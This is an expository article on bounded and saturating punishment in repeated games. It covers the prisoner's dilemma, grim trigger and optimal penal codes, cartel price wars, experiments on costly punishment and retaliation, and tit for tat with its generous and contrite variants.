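# Bounded punishment in repeated multi-agent interaction: saturating responses to a partner's defection

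## How an agent can respond to a partner's defection

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice round after round, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. Two firms that share a market play such a game, as do neighbouring states or computer programs that trade with each other. Where no court or contract binds them, the prospect of a worse response later keeps one party from taking advantage of the other. Cooperation then depends on a rule for how much to hold back, and for how long, when the partner has done less than its share.

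If the response to a defection is too weak, the partner does better by cheating, but if it is too harsh, a single slip or misunderstanding can end a relationship that was worth more to both sides than the harm the offence caused. A saturating response, in which the punishment grows with the offence but levels off at a ceiling, is one way to try to avoid both problems.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

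The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and each receives points that depend on both choices. The table lists the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both agents defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The dilemma requires only this order of payoffs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), some authors also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator receive. Here that average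 is 2.5, which is less than 3, so two agents who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The theory of the single game calls for defection in every round, but the players did not always defect. In written comments on the draft report, John Nash distinguished games with a known end from games without one. In the last round of a game with a known end, a player does better by defecting because the partner has no later chance to respond. Since both players will then defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they also have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. It does not apply to an open-ended game, which has no known last round to reason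 back from.

Nash also saw that, in an open-ended game, a fixed chance that play stops after each round is equivalent to a fixed discount on later payoffs. The discount factor δ can represent either. At δ = 0.9, an agent values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, or sees a 90% chance that there will be a next round. Fully defecting against a cooperator gains an agent 2 points at once (5 instead of 3), but it isn't worthwhile if the discounted losses that follow exceed 2 points.

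### Cooperation by degrees

Most shortfalls in practice are partial. *Modeling Prejudice* is one of several works that handle this with a continuous prisoner's dilemma: in *Modeling Prejudice and Its Effect on Societal Prosperity* (2021) each agent chooses a cooperation level between 0 (complete defection) and 1 (complete cooperation), and its payoff is an interpolation between the four payoffs of the ordinary game. For an agent that contributes x while its partner contributes y, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give

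payoff = 3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

The same expression gives the average payoff in the two-action game when x and y are probabilities of cooperating, but the partner receives different information. When an agent contributes 0.8, its partner sees that amount, whereas the partner of an agent that cooperates with probability 0.8 sees only a cooperation or a defection each round.

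The dilemma exists at every level of contribution. Each additional unit an agent contributes lowers its own payoff by 1 to 2 points, depending on how much the partner contributes, and raises the partner's payoff by 3 to 4 points. If the partner contributes everything, an agent that holds back an amount d gains 2d points and the partner loses 3d.

Much of the theory uses a simpler related game, the donation game, in which an agent can give up a payoff of c to give the other a larger benefit b, and neither amount depends on what the other does. This game also has a continuous version, in which contributions range from zero to some maximum.

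### Four shapes of response

To respond to a defection, an agent first needs a baseline, which is the contribution against which it judges its partner. The baseline can be full cooperation, an agreed level, or the partner's own average over the last k rounds, where k is the memory window. The deviation d is the amount by which the partner falls short of the baseline. If full cooperation is 1, a partner that contributed 0.6 in each of the last k rounds and does so again deviates by 0.4 from full cooperation but by 0 from its own average. The response function f(d) gives the size of the punishment for a deviation d.

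With a threshold response, the agent ignores every deviation below some tolerance and applies the same full punishment to every deviation above it. A linear response is proportional to the deviation d, so f(d) = gd, where the slope g is the punishment per unit of deviation.

A saturating response starts out like a linear one and then levels off at a ceiling M. Its simplest form is the smaller of gd and M. Other versions level off more smoothly. For example, Pant and Yu (2026) apply a hyperbolic tangent to a partner's deviations in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*.

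Under random forgiveness, the agent randomly chooses between punishing in full and not punishing at all. The usual example is generous tit for tat. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) places it in a family of strategies with two parameters: the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. Generous tit for tat sets the first to 1 and the second above 0. In a game with only two actions, an agent can't give half a punishment, but it can punish in full half the time, and a partner who cares only about averages faces the same expected loss.

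The next table shows the four shapes with arbitrary settings. The numbers are amounts of cooperation withdrawn.

| Response | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, tolerance 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, slope 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saturating, slope 2, ceiling 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Random forgiveness, one defection in three | 1 or 0, average 0.67 | 1 or 0, average 0.67 | 1 or 0, average 0.67 |

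The saturating shape lies between the threshold and the straight line, and its settings determine which it resembles more. It bends at about d = M/g. If that value is larger than any deviation the partner could make, the response is practically linear. If it is tiny, the response is close to a switch. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which documents a software platform for training agents in games that mix cooperation with competition, notes that a higher sensitivity setting makes the reaction to small deviations more step-like.

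Simulations in *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) suggest that when contributions are continuous, the exact shape of an agent's response can matter a great deal, even if the agent meets cooperation with cooperation. Agents took turns transferring part of an endowment to a partner, who received twice the amount sent. Each agent had an initial transfer and a response function that could mutate over generations. When a single parameter described the response function, cooperative reciprocity evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. With a second parameter, it often appeared but never persisted. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

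The extra parameter allowed a pattern that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, in which an agent gives more than it received when its partner gave little, and less than it received when its partner gave a lot. When nearly everyone in a population already gives nearly everything, an agent's response to a low transfer hardly matters, so selection on that part of the response function is weak. That part eventually drifts into a form that ambiguous strategies can invade. The finding concerns strategies that mutate and spread, so a designer who fixes an agent's response function in advance can probably avoid this failure. Agents that learn the function from experience may still be vulnerable, since cooperating pairs rarely encounter large deviations.

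### Size, duration and total

A ceiling M limits the size of the punishment in one round, but not the number of rounds it lasts or its total. Under the grim trigger, an agent responds to a single defection by defecting forever. Like any rule that punishes by withdrawing cooperation, the grim trigger has a limit on size, because an agent can't withdraw more than all of its cooperation, but it has no limit on duration.

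The total punishment depends on the loss per round, the number of rounds it lasts, and the discount factor. Each agent loses 2 points a round under mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. If mutual defection never ends, the loss discounted to the round of the offence is 2δ/(1 − δ), or 18 points at δ = 0.9 and 198 at δ = 0.99. The original defection gained only 2 points. A small loss per round can therefore add up to a punishment many times the size of the offence, and the multiple grows as the agents care more about the future.

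A punishment can also continue indefinitely while its total stays limited. If it halves every round, the total never exceeds twice the first round's punishment. A limit on each single punishment may do little, however, if the partner retaliates. Suppose two agents each limit themselves to one round of punishment per defection. If each counts the other's withdrawal of cooperation as a new defection, they can go on punishing each other indefinitely without either exceeding its limit.

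### When escalation can grow without limit

Escalation is a sequence in which each punishment provokes a larger one. Whether it can grow without limit depends on how the agents punish. If they only withdraw cooperation, escalation stops at full defection. Withdrawals that double from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, for example, reach that limit at the next step and stay there. Both agents then receive 1 point a round. That is a poor result, but neither can push the other below it for long, because an agent can always secure 1 point by defecting.

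Fines, attacks and sanctions have no such floor. *Winners don't punish* (2008), an experiment with human players, added them to the prisoner's dilemma as a third option beside cooperating and defecting: a player could pay to impose a cost on the other player. The logic of the game doesn't limit the size of these costs, so the experimenter has to set them. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, participants could spend 1 to 5 cents after each round to take 10 to 50 cents from the partner's account, with the 50-cent maximum chosen by the researchers. A model with a single scale from no cooperation to full cooperation cannot represent this kind of harm, so Pant and Yu leave it to companion reports in which agents choose a level of competition as well as a level of cooperation.

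The two kinds of punishment also affect the punisher's own payoff differently. An agent that withdraws cooperation saves between 1 and 2 points per unit. A selfish agent would make the same move, so the partner cannot tell from the move alone whether the agent is punishing it or just being selfish. A fine leaves less doubt about its purpose, but the punisher loses points by imposing it.

There is little good evidence that costly punishment helps between two players. In *Winners don't punish*, it typically failed to restore cooperation and in some games set off counter-punishment, whereas answering defection with defection, or forgiving it, sometimes did restore cooperation. *When Punishment Pays* argues that this result follows from the set-up, because pairs can already sustain full cooperation through tit for tat, so an agent that adds a costly fine can only lose by it. It argues that fines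 are useful in larger groups, where withdrawing cooperation hurts cooperators as well as defectors. This is a good objection to any general claim that punishment does not pay, but it concedes that fines do not help pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether punishment would help pairs if one player was stronger than the other. They too found no added benefit and, in some circumstances, more defection combined with retaliation.

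Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, ran a group experiment in which participants' actions determined the number of punishment stages. Participants recognised the threat of a feud and chose strategies that prevented one. The cost of escalation also matters. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* defines escalation narrowly, as increasing one's capacity to coerce, and argues that aggression deters when escalation is expensive but not when it is cheap. Two experiments supported this at high and low costs, but not at intermediate ones. This evidence suggests that a deliberate limit on punishment is most useful when punishment is cheap and has no natural limit.

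### Deterrence, recovery and exploitability

Three questions serve to judge any rule of response. Does it deter defection? Does it recover from mistakes? Can a partner exploit it?

Whether a punishment deters defection depends on how the partner's loss from it compares with the gain from defecting. Suppose an agent contributes everything, its partner holds back d for one round, and the agent punishes for one round, after which both return to full cooperation. The partner gains 2d points now and loses f(d) points one round later, so holding back brings no net gain if δ·f(d) is at least 2d. At δ = 0.9, a partner that holds back 0.2 gains 0.4 points, so the punishment has to take away about 0.44, which the agent can do by withdrawing 0.15 of its own cooperation. The condition has to hold for every deviation the partner could choose, including small ones, and the punishment deters only a partner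 that can foresee it.

Recovery matters because of noise, meaning mistakes in carrying out an action or in observing it. If two agents each make a mistake once in a hundred actions, they have only about a 13 percent chance of getting through a hundred rounds without one. Perfect performance between agents who never err is therefore little evidence that a rule will work in a long relationship. One also has to check whether the pair returns to cooperation after a single accidental defection, how many rounds that takes, and how many points both lose on the way. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies* models such mistakes by keeping every probability of cooperation a small distance away from 0 and 1, so that no agent is ever perfectly reliable.

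An agent's exploitability is the most a partner can gain over the whole relationship by departing from cooperation in any way. Bounding this gain is harder than showing that a single defection is deterred, because the partner may mix defection and cooperation in any pattern. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives an exact test for agents in the donation game that remember the partner's last two moves. The proof lists the sixteen deterministic strategies that condition on a player's own last two moves, and requires that none of them earn more against the agent than mutual cooperation would. An exploiter also does not need finely graded moves. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) proves that a player in the continuous donation game can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, including an extortionate one, while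 using only zero and full contribution.

The three questions favor different levels of tolerance. An agent with the threshold response from the table ignores any deviation below 0.3, so it doesn't punish small errors and can still deter full defection. But a partner that works out the threshold can hold back 0.29 every round without being punished, gaining 0.58 points a round while the tolerant agent loses 0.87.

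## Permanent and maximal punishment

Under the grim trigger, any shortfall by a partner, however small, permanently ends the agent's cooperation. James Friedman studied such strategies in 1971. According to Fudenberg and Maskin's summary of his result, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single game, provided they switch to that equilibrium permanently after any deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

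Suppose both agents use the grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 points in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it gets 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

The condition 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat is credible, because an agent whose partner will defect in every round only loses by cooperating.

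No rule can sustain full cooperation at a lower discount factor than permanent, maximal punishment can. However its partner responds, a defector can get 5 points at once and at least 1 point in each later round. If δ is below 0.5, defecting is worth more than cooperating. Partial defections are easier to deter because they gain less but trigger the same loss. At δ = 0.9, a partner that holds back 0.05 gains 0.1 points and loses 18.

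### The worst credible punishment

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, extended the case for severe punishment to repeated games in general. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so making it harsher harms no one. Suppose some system of punishments keeps the players cooperating. If each punishment is replaced with the worst one that is still credible against the player who deviated, cooperating yields the same as before and deviating yields no more, so the players still cooperate. The worst credible punishments therefore sustain whatever cooperation any other system of threats could sustain.

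A set of such punishments, one for each player, is an optimal penal code. Abreu proved that such a code always exists in the discounted games he studied, as long as players don't randomise. Every deviation by a given player, large or small, leads to the same punishment, so he concluded that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime." If the offender resists its punishment, the others restart it.

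In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst credible punishment is permanent mutual defection, so the grim trigger is already an optimal penal code. When agents can also fine each other, a punishment can be harsher than permanent defection and also shorter. In one version of the game in *Winners don't punish*, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 unit a round, mutual defection pays 0, and a player can pay 1 unit to take 4 from the other. Play continues with probability 0.75. Suppose that after any defection both players fine each other once and then go back to cooperating. Each gets −5 in the punishment round and can then expect 3 units from renewed cooperation, for a total of −2. Permanent defection would give each 0. An offender that defects during the punishment round gets −3 instead of −5, but it then faces the punishment again, which brings its total to −4.5, so it does better to go along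 with the punishment. A single round of fines is therefore credible and harsher than permanent defection. It is not the worst credible punishment, because two rounds of fines would bring the offender's total to −6.5 and it would still do better to go along with them.

### The price of permanence

Abreu's argument relies on threats that nobody has to carry out, but when agents make mistakes, they trigger the punishment. If each of two grim-trigger players errs in 1% of rounds, the chance of at least one error in a round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never resumes. The errors hardly weaken the deterrent, raising the lowest discount factor at which the grim trigger works from 0.50 to about 0.51.

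Suppose instead that both agents defect for n rounds after any defection and then start afresh. Each of those rounds costs the offender 2 points, so the punishment deters a full defection if

2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + ... + δⁿ).

One round of punishment is not enough to deter defection when δ is below 1, because the offender gains 2 points and loses only 2δ. One round could be enough if the offender returned to full cooperation while its partner was still punishing it, because it could then lose up to 3 points. The table compares longer punishments. The last column gives the value of the relationship, as a share of the value of unbroken cooperation, when δ is 0.99 and each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 1% of rounds.

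| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest δ that deters, without errors | Offender's loss at δ = 0.9 | Value kept despite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 4.9 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 18 | 56% |

Replacing three rounds of punishment with permanent defection lowers the required discount factor by only 0.04, but when errors occur it destroys 40% of the value of cooperation. Only agents that barely value the future enough to cooperate need a very long punishment. Agents that value the future most lose the most from permanent punishment. At δ = 0.9, two grim players keep 90% of the value of cooperation because they put little weight on anything after the fiftieth round.

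These figures assume that both agents know when a punishment starts and ends, and that they know the payoffs, which they need to choose n. Approximate Markov tit for tat, a method for learning agents described in a later section, computes the punishment length from estimated payoffs.

### Punishment phases in a cartel

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, used punishment phases of limited length to explain how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms in their model agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a rival has secretly overproduced or that demand was weak.

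The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing what they would without an agreement, and then restrict output again. If this punishment phase is long enough, no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still break out when demand is weak, and the firms must carry them out even though nobody has cheated. If they made an exception whenever weak demand was the more likely explanation, a firm could overproduce without fear of punishment.

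A continuation value is what the rest of the relationship is worth to the players after a given history. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) proves that the best equilibria can be built from extreme continuation values alone, a feature known as the "bang-bang" property. Under further conditions, efficient equilibria must have this property. In a cartel, as Pearce explained in a 1992 passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), the firms respond to each price by either restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst one. They only ever produce two quantities. The theorem is a direct objection to the idea that firms should fight a milder price war when the price is only slightly too low.

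Pearce's reason is that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, which distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. Suppose, for example, that an agent observes its partner's contribution with noise, as full, slightly short or far short. A cooperating partner appears slightly short in 20% of rounds and far short in 2%. A defecting partner appears slightly short in 40% and far short in another 40%. Defecting gains the partner 2 points.

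If the agent punishes only large shortfalls, defecting raises the chance of punishment by 38 percentage points. The punishment then has to take away 2/0.38, or about 5.3 points, and a partner that always cooperates loses 0.11 points a round to mistaken punishments. If the agent punishes small and large shortfalls alike, the chance rises by 58 percentage points and a punishment of 3.4 points is enough. But the agent now punishes the cooperating partner in 22% of rounds, and that partner loses 0.76 points a round, seven times as much.

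A low ceiling on punishment can cause the same problem. If a punishment can take at most 4 points, punishing large shortfalls provides only 1.52 of the 2 points of deterrence needed. To make up the difference, the agent must also take 2.4 points for each small shortfall, even though a small shortfall is only weak evidence of defection. The cooperating partner then loses 0.56 points a round, about five times what it would lose without the ceiling.

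How far this counts against saturating responses depends on the theorem's assumptions. Pearce and colleagues considered players who do not randomise, know how the signals arise, and have settled together on the best available equilibrium. An agent that doesn't know how often its partner errs can't work out the right threshold between no punishment and full punishment, and an all-or-nothing response with the wrong threshold can be very harmful.

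The signals also have to be public, so that every player knows when a punishment has begun. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) note that no comparably simple account exists, at a given discount factor, for games in which each player receives a private signal. A mistake in carrying out an action is public if both agents see what was done, but a mistake in observing an action is usually private. An agent may then punish a shortfall that its partner knows never happened, and the partner may take the punishment for an unprovoked defection.

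An extreme continuation value also doesn't imply permanent defection. It describes the whole relationship from that point on, which may include a severe phase followed by renewed cooperation. It doesn't always rule out a punishment that is intermediate on average, either. In the example with the ceiling, the agents could replace the 2.4-point punishment with a publicly observed lottery that imposes the full 4 points 60% of the time. This random forgiveness leaves the partner's expected loss unchanged. The theorem does challenge the belief that a punishment should be mild because the apparent offence was small.

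### Costly punishment among people

Human players have not used severe punishment as the theory recommends. In *Winners don't punish*, 104 people from colleges around Boston played in anonymous pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in another. Defecting gained 1 unit and cost the partner 1. These were the only options in the control sessions, while in the others a player could instead pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4.

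With either set of payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.5. Meeting this condition is not enough to produce cooperation. In the control sessions, the chance of another round was well above 0.5, yet participants cooperated in only 21.2% of decisions when the benefit was 2 units and 43.0% when it was 3.

When participants could fine each other, cooperation rose to 52.4% and 59.7% in the two versions of the game, but average payoffs did not change significantly because fines removed about as much as the extra cooperation added. In the version with the smaller benefit, an act of cooperation added 1 unit to the pair's joint total and a fine removed 5. Every hundred decisions included about 31 more acts of cooperation, which added 31 units, and 7.6 fines, which removed 38. In the other version, the extra cooperation added about 33 units per hundred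 decisions and fines removed 29.

Participants who fined more earned less. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever used a fine. The correlation alone does not prove that punishing lowered earnings, because participants chose whether to punish, and those who fined more might have happened to meet more defectors. The researchers therefore looked at how participants responded when a partner defected. Those more likely to respond with a fine still earned less, whereas the high earners usually defected in return. The negative correlation between fines and earnings also held in the last quarter of the interactions, so punishment did not become profitable as participants gained experience.

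The design did put fines at a disadvantage in one respect, since a player who imposed one could not cooperate in the same round. *When Punishment Pays* objects that most other experiments let players punish after they have chosen whether to contribute. *Winners don't punish* treats this lost opportunity as a realistic consequence of punishing.

Retaliation is a problem in experiments with a separate punishment stage. In the working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), 84 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 units a period and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. In one treatment, members then saw each other's contributions and could pay to cut another member's income in steps of 10%. Anyone whose income was cut could then pay to cut the income of the members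 responsible.

In the sessions that reshuffled the groups every period, the students punished 136 times, and the targets retaliated in a quarter of these cases. They matched the original punishment in 55.3% of their responses and exceeded it in 13.1%, so retaliation was common but rarely escalated. The threat of retaliation, which made the students less willing to punish free riders, may have had a bigger effect.

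Contributions in these three sessions averaged 3.59 units without punishment. When participants could punish and retaliate, the session averages were 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83. Nikiforakis gives the overall average as 3.77, an increase of 5%, but three sessions of equal size with those averages would give 5.03, an increase of about 40%. Both figures are far below the 10.4 units in a control session that allowed punishment without retaliation. But the control was a single session of twelve people, who already contributed 6.9 units when they could not punish. In the last period, contributions were 3.08 units with retaliation and 9.25 with punishment alone.

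The published article, Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, also concluded that when free riders could retaliate, cooperators punished less, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no means of punishment. Andrighetto et al. later ran a similar experiment and did not find that retaliation lowered cooperation. In their study, contributions and earnings depended on whether participants could communicate. Retaliation may therefore do most damage when people cannot explain what a punishment is for.

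Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, offers an explanation of why anyone would pay to strike back. If punishers give up once a target retaliates, and other group members keep cooperating despite one defector, retaliation buys a defector the freedom to go on defecting. It's an investment, costly at first and more valuable the longer the group stays together. In Wolff's model of three-person groups, neither of the cooperative strategies he considers is stable against every kind of defector once the chance of another round exceeds

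(2p + 2k − c)/(2p + 2k),

where c is the cost of cooperating, k the cost of punishing and p the damage done. If punishing costs as much as cooperating and does four times as much damage, the limit is 0.9. For the grim trigger, a longer future always makes defection less attractive. Here it can also make resistance to punishment more attractive, so severity does not automatically work better among patient agents.

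### Diminishing returns to severity

Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, asks how much a population gains when punishment becomes more severe. Some players in his model use tit for tat and the rest always defect. They meet in random pairs, and an interaction has a 25% chance of ending after each round. A player gets 8 points for defecting against a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating against a defector. A targeted punishment of intensity θ removes that fraction of the 8 points. With these payoffs, the two strategies do equally well when the share of cooperators is

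μ = 2/(6 + 8θ).

The equilibrium share of cooperators, μ, is 33% without punishment, 20% at half intensity, and about 14% at full intensity. The first half of the punishment thus lowers it by 13 percentage points and the second half by only 6. As Kangas points out, this equilibrium is unstable. Cooperation spreads to everyone if the share of cooperators starts above μ, and dies out if it starts below. At half intensity, cooperation therefore takes hold from any starting share above 20%, which is 80% of the possible range. Kangas mistakenly reads this range as the share of the population that will cooperate, giving 80% at half intensity and 86% at full intensity.

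The returns diminish because the targeted punishment applies only when a defector exploits a cooperator. Where cooperators are rare, defectors mostly meet each other, so even a severe punishment rarely applies. Kangas contrasts this with a general punishment, which lowers a defector's payoff whoever its partner is. With his numbers, among defectors, a defector expects 16 points from an interaction and a tit-for-tat player expects 14, so a general penalty of more than 2 points makes cooperation the better strategy at any starting share of cooperators. General punishment requires someone to identify defectors as a type, and a mistake affects all of a player's interactions.

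In Kangas's model, punishing does not reduce the punisher's payoff and players make no mistakes, so a harsher punishment always helps a little more. Diminishing returns would be a good reason for a ceiling if the losses from punishing rose with severity. The argument for a ceiling therefore has to rest on the losses that punishment causes when it follows an error or provokes retaliation.

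## Tit for tat and its forgiving variants

An agent that plays tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It therefore answers each defection with one defection and returns to cooperation once its partner does. In a game with only two actions, the deviation d and the punishment are each either 0 or 1, so no response could be more proportionate. Threshold, linear and saturating responses differ only when contributions can vary in degree.

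With tit for tat, one round of punishment can be enough to deter defection, because the partner has to cooperate during that round to restore mutual cooperation. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points in the first round, but in the second it cooperates while the agent defects, and gets 0 points instead of 3. The defection brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ has to be at least 2/3. Tit for tat also deters a partner from defecting in every round if δ is at least 0.5. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives the general condition as the stricter of these two. The grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5, so tit for tat is a weaker deterrent, but it allows the partner to return to cooperation after a defection.

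### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first among 14 entries. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs, in which entrants didn't know how long the games would last, and tit for tat won again.

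James Friedman entered the grim trigger in both tournaments. It came seventh in the first and 52nd in the second, where it ranked last among the 39 programs that were never the first to defect. Axelrod explains that some programs defected occasionally to test whether defection would go unpunished. The grim trigger then never cooperated again, and most of these programs eventually stopped cooperating too.

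Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit for tat because entrants knew the results of the first tournament, many had designed their programs to cooperate with rules like it, and the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. When the researchers added 209 other strategies, tit for tat fell out of the top 16. The tournaments are good evidence that tit for tat does well among programs that mostly reciprocate, but not that it is the best rule in general.

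### How one mistake echoes

The tournament programs never made a move by mistake. The next table shows what happens when two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
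| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B punishes the mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A punishes B's punishment. Neither does more than the other did, so the punishment doesn't escalate, but the feud continues until someone makes another mistake. Until then, each player averages 2.5 points a round.

A second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In round 6, A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both go on cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both go on defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake and restarts the alternation. Over many rounds, the pair spends a quarter of its time in steady cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is therefore (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round, compared with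 3 for steady cooperation.

A general formula for reactive strategies, the two-parameter family that includes generous tit for tat, gives the same result. Let p be the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q the chance after it has defected. Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a result of Martin Nowak's for how often a player with such a strategy cooperates in the long run. If r = p − q, and a prime marks the partner's values, the player's cooperation rate is

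x = (q + r·q′)/(1 − r·r′).

If each tit-for-tat player does the opposite of what it intends with probability e, then p = 1 − e and q = e. The numerator becomes 2e(1 − e) and the denominator 4e(1 − e), so each player cooperates half the time, however small e is. Each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds.

The error rate only determines how soon the pair reaches this state. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the chance that a given player cooperates falls to about 75% by the 34th round. At δ = 0.99, the pair keeps 84% of the value of unbroken cooperation. Two grim players keep only 56%, but pairs that defect together for two to five rounds and then return to cooperation keep 94% to 97%.

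Tit for tat is also a less credible threat than the grim trigger. After a partner's mistaken defection, an agent that retaliates gets 5 points, then 0, then 5 again, and so on. If it lets the defection pass, it gets 3 points every round, which is worth more whenever δ is above 2/3. An agent patient enough to be deterred by tit for tat would therefore usually do better not to punish its partner's mistakes.

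### Generous tit for tat

Generous tit for tat is the reactive strategy with p = 1 and q above 0, where q is the chance that a player forgives a defection. When two such players meet, each retaliates against a defection with probability 1 − q, so a single mistake leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, or two if q is 1/3.

Forgiveness also makes defection cheaper, which sets an upper limit on q. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points and loses 3 points with probability 1 − q. If it values the next round as much as this one, defecting brings no net gain as long as

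3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which gives q ≤ 1/3.

A partner that defects in every round gets 5 points with probability q and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. This exceeds 3 points only if q is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit. When the partner discounts the future by a factor δ per round, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 at δ = 0.9.

The table's third column gives the long-run payoff of two generous players who each err in 1% of rounds. The last two columns give a partner's payoff per round against a generous player when the partner defects in every other round or in every round, and neither makes mistakes.

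| Chance of forgiving, q | Retaliations after one mistake | Payoff despite errors | Partner defects every other round | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

At q = 0.5, a partner that defects every other round earns more than it would by cooperating. If q is above 0.6, it earns even more by always defecting.

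Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness. Forgiving one defection in ten (q = 0.1) raises the payoff from 2.25 to 2.91, while raising q further to its limit of 1/3 adds only 0.06. Extra forgiveness helps more when players err more often. With errors in 5% of rounds, raising q from 0.1 to 1/3 increases the payoff from 2.67 to 2.86.

An agent also has a reason to keep q below the limit of 1/3. At the limit, a partner can't profit from defecting, but it can defect every other round without losing points. It still gets 3 points a round, the same as it would get by cooperating, while the agent gets only 2.17.

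### Contrite tit for tat

Under contrite tit for tat, an agent that has defected by mistake does not retaliate when its partner punishes it. In the example above, A still defects by mistake in round 2 and B punishes it in round 3. But in round 4, A cooperates because its own mistake caused B's defection. B also cooperates because A cooperated in round 3, which ends the feud. Over rounds 2 and 3, each player gets 5 points instead of 6.

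When an agent defects by mistake, contrition ends the resulting feud after one punishment, without letting its partner gain more from deliberate defection. A contrite agent still punishes every defection except those provoked by its own mistake, whereas a generous agent leaves some deliberate defections unpunished.

Contrite tit for tat requires both players to agree on who was at fault. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that the strategy depends on public information about the players' standing. If B mistakenly sees A defect and punishes it, A has nothing to be contrite about and retaliates, and the two then alternate defections as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. Generous tit for tat can end this feud too, because forgiving a defection doesn't require knowing what caused it.

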